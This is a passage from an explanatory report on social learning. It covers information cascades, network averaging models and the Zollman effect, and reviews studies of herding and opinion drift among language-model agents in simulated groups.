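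Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, and make them more often when the expected loss is smaller. People whose signal contradicts a cascade lose less by going against it, so they break away more often than people whose signal agrees with it. Everyone knows this and updates their beliefs accordingly. Every choice therefore carries some information, and beliefs eventually converge on the truth.

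People lose earnings by relying too much on their own signals. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments and found that the average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1. Someone maximising her chance of being right would go against it at anything above even odds. The threshold matters in these games because, when signals are right two-thirds of the time, an agent whose signal contradicts two matching choices faces odds of exactly 2 to 1 that her signal is wrong. When following others was best, participants earned 53% of the possible payoff on average.

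In a comment with the same title, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) challenged how Weizsäcker estimated what each choice was worth. With their improved measure, people still gave too little weight to others' choices, but the error was significantly smaller than in Weizsäcker's estimate. By either measure, this tendency costs an individual money but helps the people who choose after her, as in Rich and Liu's simulation of the third agent who reports her own signal.

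### Rational groupthink

Agents who watch each other's choices can lose information even when they choose more than once. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies this case with Bayesian agents. In every round, each agent gets a new private signal, picks the action that looks best for that round, and then sees what all the others picked.

These agents eventually learn the truth, but how fast they learn depends on what they observe. For an agent who works alone, the chance of a mistake after t rounds shrinks roughly like e^(−rt), where r depends on how informative the signals are. If n agents share all their signals, it shrinks like e^(−nrt), because they collect evidence n times as fast. But if they see only each other's actions, and the signals are normally distributed (a bell curve), the chance of a mistake can't shrink faster than e^(−4rt), however many agents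 there are.

One of those four units comes from the agent's own signals, so in the long run, watching any number of other people teaches her less than seeing three other people's signals would. A group of 100 uses at most 4% of its private information. Harel and colleagues prove a similar limit for other kinds of signal, with a different constant in place of 4.

Agents who watch each other's choices lose information when an early consensus happens to be wrong. To abandon it, an agent needs private evidence strong enough to outweigh everyone else's agreement. Each round without dissent adds a little more evidence for the consensus, so the private evidence needed to abandon it grows. Meanwhile, the agents keep receiving private signals. Harel and colleagues show that if everyone has been choosing the wrong action for long enough, each agent's own signals almost certainly point strongly to the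 right one. The agents would all change their minds if they pooled their signals, but no agent's own signals are strong enough to outweigh the consensus. This happens without any pressure to agree, since the agents care only about being right.

That situation is rare, and becomes rarer with time. The theorem describes how fast agents learn in the long run, and adding agents with signals of the same quality still improves early choices. To study early choices, Harel and colleagues keep the total amount of evidence in each round fixed and divide it among more and more agents. As the group grows, the probability that everyone repeats the first round's majority choice from the second round through any fixed later round approaches 1. That majority is right at most 84% of the time, whereas agents who shared their signals would be right 97.7% of the time after four rounds.

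### The early agent whom the last one can't see

Agents can lose information even when each reports her exact degree of belief. *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Dasaratha and He, 2026) studies agents who each act once, after receiving a normally distributed signal. They announce their exact probabilities, which rules out the ordinary cascade. Since everyone also knows the full network and updates perfectly, any loss of information must come from who observes whom.

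Consider four agents. Agent 1 announces her belief, agents 2 and 3 both see it and combine it with their own signals, and agent 4 sees agents 2 and 3. If we express each signal as log odds, so that independent pieces of evidence add up, agent 2 reports λ₁ + λ₂ and agent 3 reports λ₁ + λ₃. Adding the two reports would count λ₁ twice. If agent 4 can also see agent 1, she subtracts the extra copy and gets

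λ₄ + (λ₁ + λ₂) + (λ₁ + λ₃) − λ₁ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄

which uses all four signals perfectly. If she can't see agent 1, she has no way to separate λ₁ from the rest. The best she can do is give each report a weight of two-thirds, which still counts agent 1's signal too much and undercounts those of agents 2 and 3. Her belief is then as accurate as if she had seen 3⅔ independent signals instead of four.

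The loss is small but grows quickly with more agents in the middle. Dasaratha and He's formulas give the following accuracies for the last agent, measured in independent signals.

| Agents in the middle | No early agent | Only the middle agents see the early agent | Everyone sees the early agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.67 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 4.64 | 12 |
| 100 | 101 | 4.96 | 102 |

If everyone in the middle sees an early agent whom the last agent can't see, the last agent's accuracy stays below that of five signals, even with a million people in the middle. As the number of middle agents grows, the random errors in their own signals cancel out when their reports are averaged, but the early agent's error remains because it is in every report. The average then separates the two possible answers twice as clearly as a single signal does, with the same amount of noise, which makes it worth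 four signals. The last agent's own signal raises the limit to five. If one signal is right 70% of the time, five together are right about 88% of the time, while 101 together are almost never wrong.

Whether the early agent helps or harms the last agent depends on how many people are in the middle. With two, the last agent is better off because of her, and with three she makes no difference. With four or more, the last agent would learn more without her. The harm disappears if the last agent can see her choice directly, so it comes from an influence that the people in the middle share and the last agent can't see.

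The same thing happens repeatedly in organisations where each cohort learns from the one before. Dasaratha and He show that if everyone sees the whole previous generation and nobody else, each new generation eventually adds less than two signals' worth of knowledge, however many members it has. In this setting, a mentorship scheme in which seniors tell newcomers their private evidence as well as their conclusions can prevent almost all of the information loss. In their simulations on Facebook friendship networks at American colleges, the loss ranged from about a quarter to three-quarters of the available signals.

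### Popular songs

The theory so far has assumed that one answer is correct, but popularity can also depend on the order in which people happen to choose when the choice is a matter of taste. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in 2006 with the Music Lab, an online market of 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them, and decided whether to download them.

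In each of two experiments, Salganik and colleagues divided participants among nine separate "worlds". One independent world showed no download counts, and eight social-influence worlds showed how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The first experiment arranged the songs in random order on a grid. The second listed them by number of downloads, which made popular songs the easiest to find.

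Downloads became more unequal when people saw the counts, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. But good songs tended to recover. Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the data in 2022 and found that popularity moved closer to the independent world's ranking as downloads accumulated.

### The Music Lab with language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. For each model, they ran one independent world with 1,440 agents, eight worlds with weak influence and eight with strong influence. The worlds with influence had 720 agents each, which brought the total across all models to 168,480. Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music.

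The agents took turns. Each saw the titles of the same 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In the weak-influence worlds, the agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order. In the strong-influence worlds, they also saw these counts, but the most recommended songs were listed first.

Hashemi and colleagues measured three things:

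- *Divergence* is how far a world's recommendations depart from the independent world's. If p is a song's share of recommendations in the influence world and q its share in the independent one, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all songs (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), after a small adjustment to avoid shares of zero. With two songs that each had half the recommendations independently, a shift to 80% and 20% gives a divergence of about 0.19.
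- *Unpredictability* is how much a song's share differs between two worlds with the same model and the same kind of influence, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs.
- *Self-correction* is a change over time. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the independent ranking. A closer match in the later half means that the world corrected itself.

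All 13 models diverged from their independent choices under both kinds of influence. Their average divergence was about nine times that of people under weak influence and about four times that of people under strong influence. Unpredictability averaged 0.0239 under strong influence, compared with 0.0028 in the independent worlds. The average song's share is 1/48, or 0.0208, so the typical gap between two worlds was larger than a typical song's share.

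The language models differed most clearly from people in self-correction. In the original Music Lab data, the later half matched the independent ranking better than the earlier half in 15 of 16 worlds. With the language models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The models might still have corrected themselves in a longer experiment.

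Another way to look for runaway popularity is to ask what best predicts a song's success. The table shows how strongly songs' shares in the influence worlds correlate with their shares in the independent world. It also shows how strongly songs' shares among the first 30 agents in an influence world correlate with their shares among all later agents in that world.

| Population | Weak: independent share | Weak: first 30 | Strong: independent share | Strong: first 30 |
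|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Other models, average | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |

The most extreme case was the small model Gemma 3 4B under strong influence. The first 30 agents' choices predicted songs' later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while the songs' independent appeal predicted shares very poorly (0.118). It is a sign of herding when early choices predict later ones much better than independent appeal does, as they do for the models without reasoning. A high figure for the first 30 agents is not enough to prove herding, because agents running on the same model may like the same songs.

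### Which models herd less

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were considerably more resistant to influence. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, and the reasoning models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people. The table also shows that reasoning models as a group stayed closer to independent appeal than people did. Language models therefore do not always herd more than people.

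More capable models also herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's divergence with its score on a general index of AI capability and found a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The second correlation is borderline and could be chance. With only 13 models, the effects of capability and reasoning are hard to separate, because the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others about 11. More capable models didn't reliably correct themselves either. None of the 13 was among the strongest available when the study appeared in October 2026, so the best current models may well herd less on this task.

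The comparison with people is rough because the two groups did different tasks. People listened to real bands, sampled as many songs as they wanted and downloaded the ones they liked. The agents read lyrics without hearing the music, had to pick exactly four songs, and made recommendations instead of downloading. When Hashemi and colleagues let the agents pick 12 songs, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, so the task's details affect the result. Only a new experiment with people doing the agents' task could show how much of the difference comes from the models.

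People also strongly preferred songs near the top of the list, even in the independent world, while most of the models hardly did. Part of the human herding in the ranked list may therefore have been a reluctance to scroll, in which case the study understates how much more the models respond to popularity than people do. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing this directly by putting the least popular songs first, but they haven't done so.

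The agents had to choose four titles before reading any lyrics, so it was sensible to pick songs that many earlier agents had read and recommended. The recommendation counts contained real information at first. Later, as in a cascade, thousands of recommendations mostly reflected which songs happened to attract attention early, and the agents couldn't tell this from the counts.

### Hiring with nothing hidden

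In cascades, groupthink and Dasaratha and He's networks, agents go wrong because they can't see all of each other's evidence. *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025) removes that limitation. In its simulated job market, ten managers repeatedly hire from ten groups of candidates and see whether each hire succeeds. Isolated managers see only their own results, while connected managers see everyone's choices and results in full and without distortion.

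The first managers were Bayesian programs. In each round, a program draws a random guess of every group's success rate from its current beliefs and hires from the group with the highest guess. It tries uncertain groups fairly often at first and less often as it learns. Gao and Bai ran these programs for 1,000 rounds, then ran similar experiments with GPT-4o for 200 rounds and with 2,000 people for 50 rounds. The people played in teams of ten and earned bonuses for good hires.

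When one group really was better, connected managers earned higher total rewards than isolated ones, by 2.1% for the Bayesian programs, 4.75% for GPT-4o and 17% for people. Connected Bayesian programs found the best group about 170 rounds sooner than isolated ones.

When all ten groups were equally good, sharing results did not increase the Bayesian managers' rewards, but it changed whom they hired. Isolated Bayesian managers made about 10% of their hires from each group, and no group got more than 20%. Connected ones gave more than half of the jobs to a few groups and less than 1% to some others. Connected GPT-4o managers made about 80% of their hires from a single group. In over 78% of the trials with connected people, one group got more than half of the hires in the last round.

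An isolated manager may come to favour a group that happened to do well early on, but other managers see different early results and favour different groups, so their preferences partly cancel out across the market. Connected managers all respond to the same results, so they tend to favour the same groups. They also see ten times as many results, so they become confident ten times as fast and stop experimenting sooner. A group with a few early failures then gets hardly any chances to show that it is just as good. Similarly, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' pair of scientists gave up on the best action after the same bad start.

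Only the Bayesian part of the study supports the claim that rational learning is enough to cause this concentration. GPT-4o and the human participants didn't behave like perfect Bayesians, and GPT-4o worked from summaries of the results that Gao and Bai's software had prepared. The concentration was also weakest among the Bayesian programs. Gao and Bai measured it by entropy, which is 3.32 bits when ten groups get equal shares and zero when one group gets everything. Connecting the managers lowered entropy by 0.37 bits for the Bayesian programs, 1.71 for GPT-4o and 1.50 for people. These figures are hard to compare because the numbers of rounds differed, but entropy fell in all three cases. A later version of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds hiring professionals and reports the same pattern.

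The connected managers may not be collectively irrational. If all the groups are equally good, employers lose nothing by hiring mostly from one of them, and their rewards were indeed the same. Candidates from the unlucky groups do lose. Gao and Bai found that the concentration shrank when managers experimented more or started with optimistic beliefs about every group, but neither change eliminated it.

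## How network position decides whose evidence counts

In Gao and Bai's hiring market, every connected manager saw every result. In most groups, people hear from only a few others, and some have far more listeners than the rest. If agents keep revising their opinions after hearing their neighbours, the final opinion depends on both what each agent knows and their position in the network.

The standard model of this process comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each agent starts with a numerical estimate, such as the number of beans in a jar. In every round she replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates she hears, usually including her own. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and agent i's weights add up to 1, her next estimate is

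xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weights stay the same in every round.

Suppose nine agents form a star network. The hub gives equal weight to all nine estimates, and each outer agent gives half her weight to her own estimate and half to the hub's. The hub starts with an estimate of 190 beans, and everyone else starts with 100.

| Round | Hub | Each outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 190 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 145 |
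| 2 | 141.1 | 127.5 |
| 3 | 129.0 | 134.3 |
| Eventually | 132.4 | 132.4 |

The plain average of the nine starting estimates is 110. The hub reaches 110 after one round and then moves away from it, because the outer agents moved towards the hub's old estimate in that same round.

The agents always reach a consensus if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, and at least one agent gives some weight to her own estimate. If no agent does, they may never settle. For example, two agents who each adopt the other's estimate will swap opinions forever.

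### Influence weights

The consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates, Σ sᵢxᵢ(0). The number sᵢ is agent i's influence weight, her share of the final opinion. Influence weights add up to 1 and satisfy

sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢTᵢⱼ

This equation holds because the consensus has to be the same whether we calculate it from the starting estimates or from the estimates one round later. It implies that an agent is influential when influential agents listen to her. Google's PageRank measures the importance of web pages in a similar way.

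Influence weights are easier to calculate when all links run both ways and each agent gives equal weight to everyone she hears, including herself. An agent's influence weight is then the number of agents she hears, counting herself, divided by the sum of those numbers for the whole group. In the star, the hub hears nine agents and each of the eight outer agents hears two, so the hub's influence weight is 9/25, or 0.36. The consensus is therefore 0.36 × 190 + 0.64 × 100 = 132.4, as in the table.

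Unequal influence makes the consensus less accurate. If the starting estimates have independent errors with variance σ², the consensus has an error variance of σ² Σ sᵢ². A plain average of N estimates has a variance of σ²/N. The consensus is therefore as accurate as a plain average of

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

estimates, which is the effective number of estimates. It equals the size of the group when everyone has the same influence, and 1 when a single agent has all of it. For the four nine-agent networks from the start of the report, with equal weights, the results are as follows.

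| Shape | Largest influence weight | Effective number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.11 | 9 |
| Complete network | 0.11 | 9 |
| Tree | 0.20 | 7.5 |
| Star | 0.36 | 5.5 |

In the tree, the two agents in the middle layer have the most influence, because each hears four others. The agent at the top hears only two and has an influence weight of 0.12. This applies only when opinions travel both up and down the tree.

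### A hub among 100 agents

Adding agents to a star helps surprisingly little. With n agents, the hub's influence weight is n/(3n−2) and each outer agent's is 2/(3n−2). For 100 agents, that is about 0.34 for the hub and 0.007 for each of the others. The effective number of estimates is

(3n−2)² / (n² + 4n − 4)

or about 8.5. With 1,000 agents it is 8.95, and it never reaches 9. The hub always keeps more than a third of the influence, so at least a ninth of the variance of its own error stays in the consensus, however many agents join.

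The hub's influence depends on how much weight it receives relative to how much it gives. If each of the 99 outer agents gave the hub 1% of her weight and kept 99% for herself, everyone would have the same influence and the consensus would use all 100 estimates. But the group would converge more slowly, because differences between outer agents would take about 69 rounds to halve, compared with one round when they give the hub half their weight.

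Speed and accuracy don't always conflict in this way. A complete network with equal weights reaches the plain average in one round. If everyone listens only to one person, the group also agrees after one round, but on that person's estimate.

### When a large society finds the truth

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) ask when this kind of averaging leads a very large society to the truth. They assume that the starting estimates are independent and correct on average, and that no agent's estimate is close to perfect. They prove that, as the society grows, its consensus converges to the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero.

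If one agent keeps a fixed share of the influence as the group grows, that share of her error remains in the consensus. The individual errors cancel out if everyone's share becomes negligible, which can happen even when some people have ten times as many listeners as others. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel had earlier reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they studied when a group of fixed size makes the best possible use of its information, which requires very particular weights.

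Golub and Jackson prove that a society does not reliably converge to the truth if it has a prominent group that stays below a fixed size as the society grows. A group is prominent if everyone outside it gives it at least some minimum share of attention, directly or through others, and that minimum doesn't shrink as the society grows.

To see why, suppose the truth is 0, the prominent group starts at 1, and everyone else starts at 0 but gives the group at least 10% of their weight. After one round, everyone outside the group is at 0.1 or higher, and only the group could bring them back to 0. But if the group had enough influence to do that, its mistaken starting estimates would also have had enough influence to mislead everyone.

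An agent can also dominate a society in which few people listen to her directly. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, agents stand in a line, and each gives 90% of her weight to the person in front and 10% to the person behind. The agent at the front, who gives the 90% to herself, has an influence weight of about 0.89. The consensus is worth only 1.25 independent estimates, however long the line is.

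DeGroot's model assumes that everyone starts with an opinion. In *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021), most agents start without one and adopt the first opinion that reaches them. An informed agent's influence then depends mainly on how many people first hear about the matter through her, and on how well connected those people are. In some networks, this gives one agent nearly all the influence even though she doesn't have unusually many links. In the paper's simulations on the social networks of 75 Indian villages, this process lost an average of 22.4% of the information, and 34.4% when the informed agents started close together.

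### Is repeated averaging rational?

The first round of averaging can match Bayesian updating exactly. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, an agent should weight each one by its precision (one divided by its variance), so equal weights are right when all the estimates are equally precise.

The mistake begins in the second round, when the agents treat their neighbours' revised estimates as new evidence. In the star of nine, each outer agent's revised estimate of 145 gives half its weight to the hub's original estimate of 190. When the hub averages these estimates, it counts its own original estimate eight more times. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias".

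Bayesian agents who knew the network would avoid this error. After the first round, the hub would stay at 110 and ignore the revised estimates, which contain no new information. The outer agents would recognise 110 as the average of all nine estimates and adopt it. Everyone would then use all the evidence, so the star network would not make the group less accurate. Dasaratha and He's agents correct for repetition in a similar way when they can see where it comes from.

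Agents who keep averaging are therefore not fully rational by the standard of coherence. The loss from nine estimates to 5.5 depends on both a lopsided network and a naive rule; the same rule loses nothing in a ring. Averaging is still sensible because it requires no knowledge of the network, and as long as the starting estimates are independent and equally good, the consensus is never less accurate than a single agent's starting estimate. The hub, however, would have done better to stop listening after the first round.

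People seem to behave more like averagers than like ideal Bayesians. Banerjee and colleagues cite several laboratory experiments in which DeGroot's model or a similar one described learning better than Bayes' rule. Golub and Jackson cite work by Choi, Gale and Kariv, who found that people in three-person networks often update fairly well but have trouble judging repeated or indirect information.

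### Holding on to a first opinion

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the model in 1990 to agents who stay attached to their starting opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model,

xᵢ(t+1) = (1−λᵢ)xᵢ(0) + λᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

where λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is agent i's openness to influence. At λ = 1 this is DeGroot's model. At lower values the agents usually settle into lasting disagreement instead of a consensus.

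Stubbornness can improve the group's average opinion. If all 100 agents in the star have λ = 0.5, the hub's share of the average final opinion falls from 0.34 to 0.20, and that average is as accurate as the mean of 20.7 independent estimates instead of 8.5. Each agent keeps bringing its own evidence back into the discussion, which limits the hub's influence. The group benefits when its members are less easily persuaded, as it does when people hold out against a cascade, but the agents no longer reach agreement.

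### Estimation experiments with people

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people estimate better after learning one another's estimates. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked students in Zurich to answer factual questions several times, and in some conditions showed them the other participants' estimates between attempts. The estimates became more alike and participants grew more confident, but the group as a whole didn't become more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds by reducing the diversity of estimates.

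Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that in decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the average estimate became more accurate even as opinions converged. People who were further from the truth tended to revise more, which gave accurate people more influence. In centralised networks, the average moved towards the hub's estimate, so its accuracy depended heavily on whether the hub pulled it towards the truth.

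Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that the network is only part of the explanation. Golub and Jackson's theorem assumes that starting estimates are correct on average, but people's numerical guesses are often skewed, with many low guesses and a few enormous ones that strongly affect a plain average.

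Suppose a jar contains 100 beans, nine people guess 80, and one guesses 1,000. The plain average is 172. Now suppose the group's estimate gives one-third of the weight to a randomly chosen hub's guess and two-thirds to the plain average. There is a 90% chance that the hub guessed 80, which improves the estimate to 141, and a 10% chance that the hub guessed 1,000, which worsens it to 448.

To test this idea, Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. For each task, they measured whether a skewed (log-normal) curve or an ordinary bell curve fitted the starting estimates better. Errors were lower with decentralised influence when the bell curve fitted better, and with centralised influence when the skewed curve did, which was the case for most tasks.

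This result challenges Golub and Jackson less than it seems to. In their theoretical analysis, Almaatouq and colleagues measure how often the centralised estimate is closer to the truth, but not by how much. If a group wants to minimise its average squared error, equal weights are always better than a random hub, because both methods have the same bias and equal weights have less variance. In the bean example, the one large error outweighs the nine improvements by this measure. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure depends on the application.

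Their reanalysis also assumes that any conversation makes influence more centralised than no conversation. That is reasonable, but it means some of the benefit they attribute to centralisation might come from people with wild guesses correcting themselves, as Becker and colleagues observed.

### Do language models average their opinions?

Language-model agents reach agreement much as DeGroot's model predicts, but often settle on a different opinion from the one it predicts. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. They told the agents how much weight to give their own opinions and their neighbours', and used another language model to score each message. Disagreement shrank exponentially, at close to the rate that the network's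 structure implied. But when the researchers used the influence weights to predict whether agents would end up for, neutral or against, they were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The groups tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, largely regardless of their initial opinions.

Attachment to initial opinions is one possible explanation. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which includes this attachment, to ten-round discussions of multiple-choice questions by agents running on six language models. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated probabilities. When they fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. However, they don't report how well DeGroot's model fitted the same discussions. Each group also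 contained one agent told to defend a wrong answer throughout, which favours a model that allows for stubbornness.

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted both models to discussions among groups of five agents about a fictional person called Noah. DeGroot's model had smaller errors for all five language models they tried, and it fitted DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly. This doesn't settle which model is better, because the two were fitted to different conversations. For the Friedkin–Johnsen runs, the researchers reminded the agents of their initial opinions, but the agents were still very open to influence, with average λ between 0.82 and 0.98.

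*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) offers the fairest comparison, because it fits several models of opinion change to the same discussions. Groups of 30 agents running on Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 or Gemma 3 argued about climate change, vaccines or gun control. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted their opinions no better than DeGroot's did, although the prompts kept reminding agents of their initial stance. Adding a pull towards a fixed opinion, specific to the language model and topic, improved the predictions in every case except Gemma 3 on climate change, and cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

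The current evidence therefore doesn't show that the Friedkin–Johnsen model generally describes language-model agents better than simple averaging. The studies may differ because their agents discussed different subjects. A language model has no prior view of a fictional Noah, so averaging describes its behaviour well, but it often has a view about vaccines and returns to it whatever its neighbours say. Probine and colleagues caution that their bias term could also reflect the prompts or the way they measured opinions.

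This pull towards a fixed opinion can lead a group to agree without anyone's starting evidence influencing the result, whatever their position in the network. If every agent gives the model's built-in opinion a quarter of the weight at each step and has no attachment to her initial opinion, only about 6% of the weight remains on the initial opinions after ten steps, and eventually none does.

### Small biases that add up

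*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured this drift in eight small language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Dhayalkar told each model that it had assigned one probability to a claim and a peer had assigned another, then recorded the model's revised probability. An agent that averaged the two would end up between them. The models' revised probabilities fell outside that range in 22% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these shifts also occurred without a peer, but in 5% to 24% of the cases with substantial disagreement, the model moved away from its peer.

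A small bias in each exchange can become a large one in a group. Dhayalkar used the measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. With four of the eight models, most populations came to believe false claims, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. With the two smallest models, populations that started with an average belief of 30% ended at the same average as those that started at 70%.

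Network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the populations' final opinions. But this test is weak evidence about hubs. In DeGroot's model, connectivity mainly determines how fast agents agree, and when starting opinions are scattered at random among 10,000 agents, the network would hardly change the final average. The model was wrong here about the starting average, which should have determined nearly all of the final opinions. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the language model moved it by up to 0.82.

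Holding on to an initial opinion limits this drift. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested groups that should have reached a consensus of 0.50 by averaging. The groups ended at 0.44 and 0.50 with two OpenAI models, 0.15 with an Anthropic model and 0.01 with a Meta model. Groups whose agents stayed anchored to their initial opinions drifted much less. So designers may have reason to build in anchoring, even if language models don't anchor by default.

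### How many estimates a team of language models is worth

Position still matters when designers restrict what each agent reads. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models agents who concentrate on their most prominent sources. If attention is so narrow that everyone follows the same agent, and that agent follows one other, the consensus is worth at most eight estimates, however large the group. If agents instead attend equally to everyone they can hear, the result depends on how many links each agent has, as in the table of network shapes. The group then uses all its estimates only when every agent has the same number of links.

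In one test, 16 agents running on Qwen2.5-7B played Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify a hidden adversary. With the adversary at the network's hub, the villagers almost never identified it when agents read only the most prominent players' messages. Their success rate was 61 percentage points higher when agents read widely. Liu and colleagues' software controlled which messages each agent saw, so the result shows the danger of reading narrowly, but it doesn't show that language models naturally ignore most of what they read.

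Liu and colleagues also propose discounting any agent that receives more than its share of attention. If every agent receives as much total weight as it gives, all influence weights become equal. With one adjustment per round, the villagers' success rate under narrow attention rose only from 5% to 18%, partly because the game ended before the adjustments had taken full effect.

Averaging the estimates of agents with equal influence helps less if the agents make the same mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents with the same underlying model, documents or tools may supply much less independent information than their three messages appear to contain. The formula 1/Σsᵢ² assumes independent errors. If the errors of every pair of agents have a correlation of ρ, a plain average of n estimates is only as accurate as an average of n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent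 ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 100 agents with equal influence are equivalent to 4.8 independent estimates, fewer than the 8.5 from a star of 100 agents with independent errors.

Discussion can still make language models more accurate. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from photographs. The average of 12 estimates that groups had agreed on after discussion was much more accurate than the average of 36 individual estimates. Agents in a discussion can explain how they counted and point out one another's mistakes, whereas agents in DeGroot's model exchange only numbers.

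## How dense connections and local majorities mislead a group

Agents in DeGroot's model start with all the evidence they will ever have, whereas scientists keep collecting it. What scientists hear from colleagues affects which experiments they do next, so sharing every result can make a community less likely to find the truth. Philosophers call this the Zollman effect, after Kevin Zollman, who described it in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

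### Giving up on the better treatment

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is either better or worse. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only two of them, C and D, try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both trials go badly. All four agree that a bad result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each bad result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds. The table shows how likely each researcher thinks it is that the new treatment is better.

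| Researcher | Before the trials | After both results | After her own result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If they share their results, all four fall below 50% confidence in the new treatment and use the old one from then on. They learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4², or 16%. If D hadn't heard about C's trial, she would have tried the new treatment again and might have found that it was better.

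Unlike agents in a cascade, these researchers see every result. They use all the evidence they have but, like Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' pair of scientists, stop collecting it too soon. Each researcher also thinks only about her next patients. If she cared about what another trial would teach everyone, she might keep using a treatment even though she gave it only a 46% chance of being better.

### Rings and complete networks

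To compare networks, Zollman ran simulations using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. The simulated researchers know that the new treatment's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%, and they start with random beliefs about which it is. In each round, every researcher gives her preferred treatment to 1,000 patients and updates her beliefs using her own results and her neighbours'. A run ends when everyone has abandoned the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

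About 97% of ten-researcher communities connected in a ring settle on the better treatment, compared with about 89% of those in a complete network. But complete networks settle on it much faster, because good results spread as quickly as bad ones.

Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six researchers. Success generally fell as the number of links rose, but it didn't depend on how unequally the links were divided, so the harm in this model comes from density rather than a hub's influence. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers switched treatments in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size. If the new treatment is worse, researchers in every network eventually reach the right answer, because anyone who keeps using it keeps producing evidence against it.

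### Hard problems and small groups

The effect depends heavily on how hard the question is. When the new treatment works 50.1% of the time, a batch of 1,000 trials has a 46% chance of producing fewer than 500 successes, a result that counts as evidence against the treatment. At a success rate of 52.5%, that chance is only 5%, so a whole community is much less likely to get misleading results.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with many other settings. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5% and above. The advantage grew with smaller batches of trials and shrank with more researchers. With 100 researchers and the original success rate of 50.1%, the ring was right in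 every run and the complete network in 99.12% of them, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

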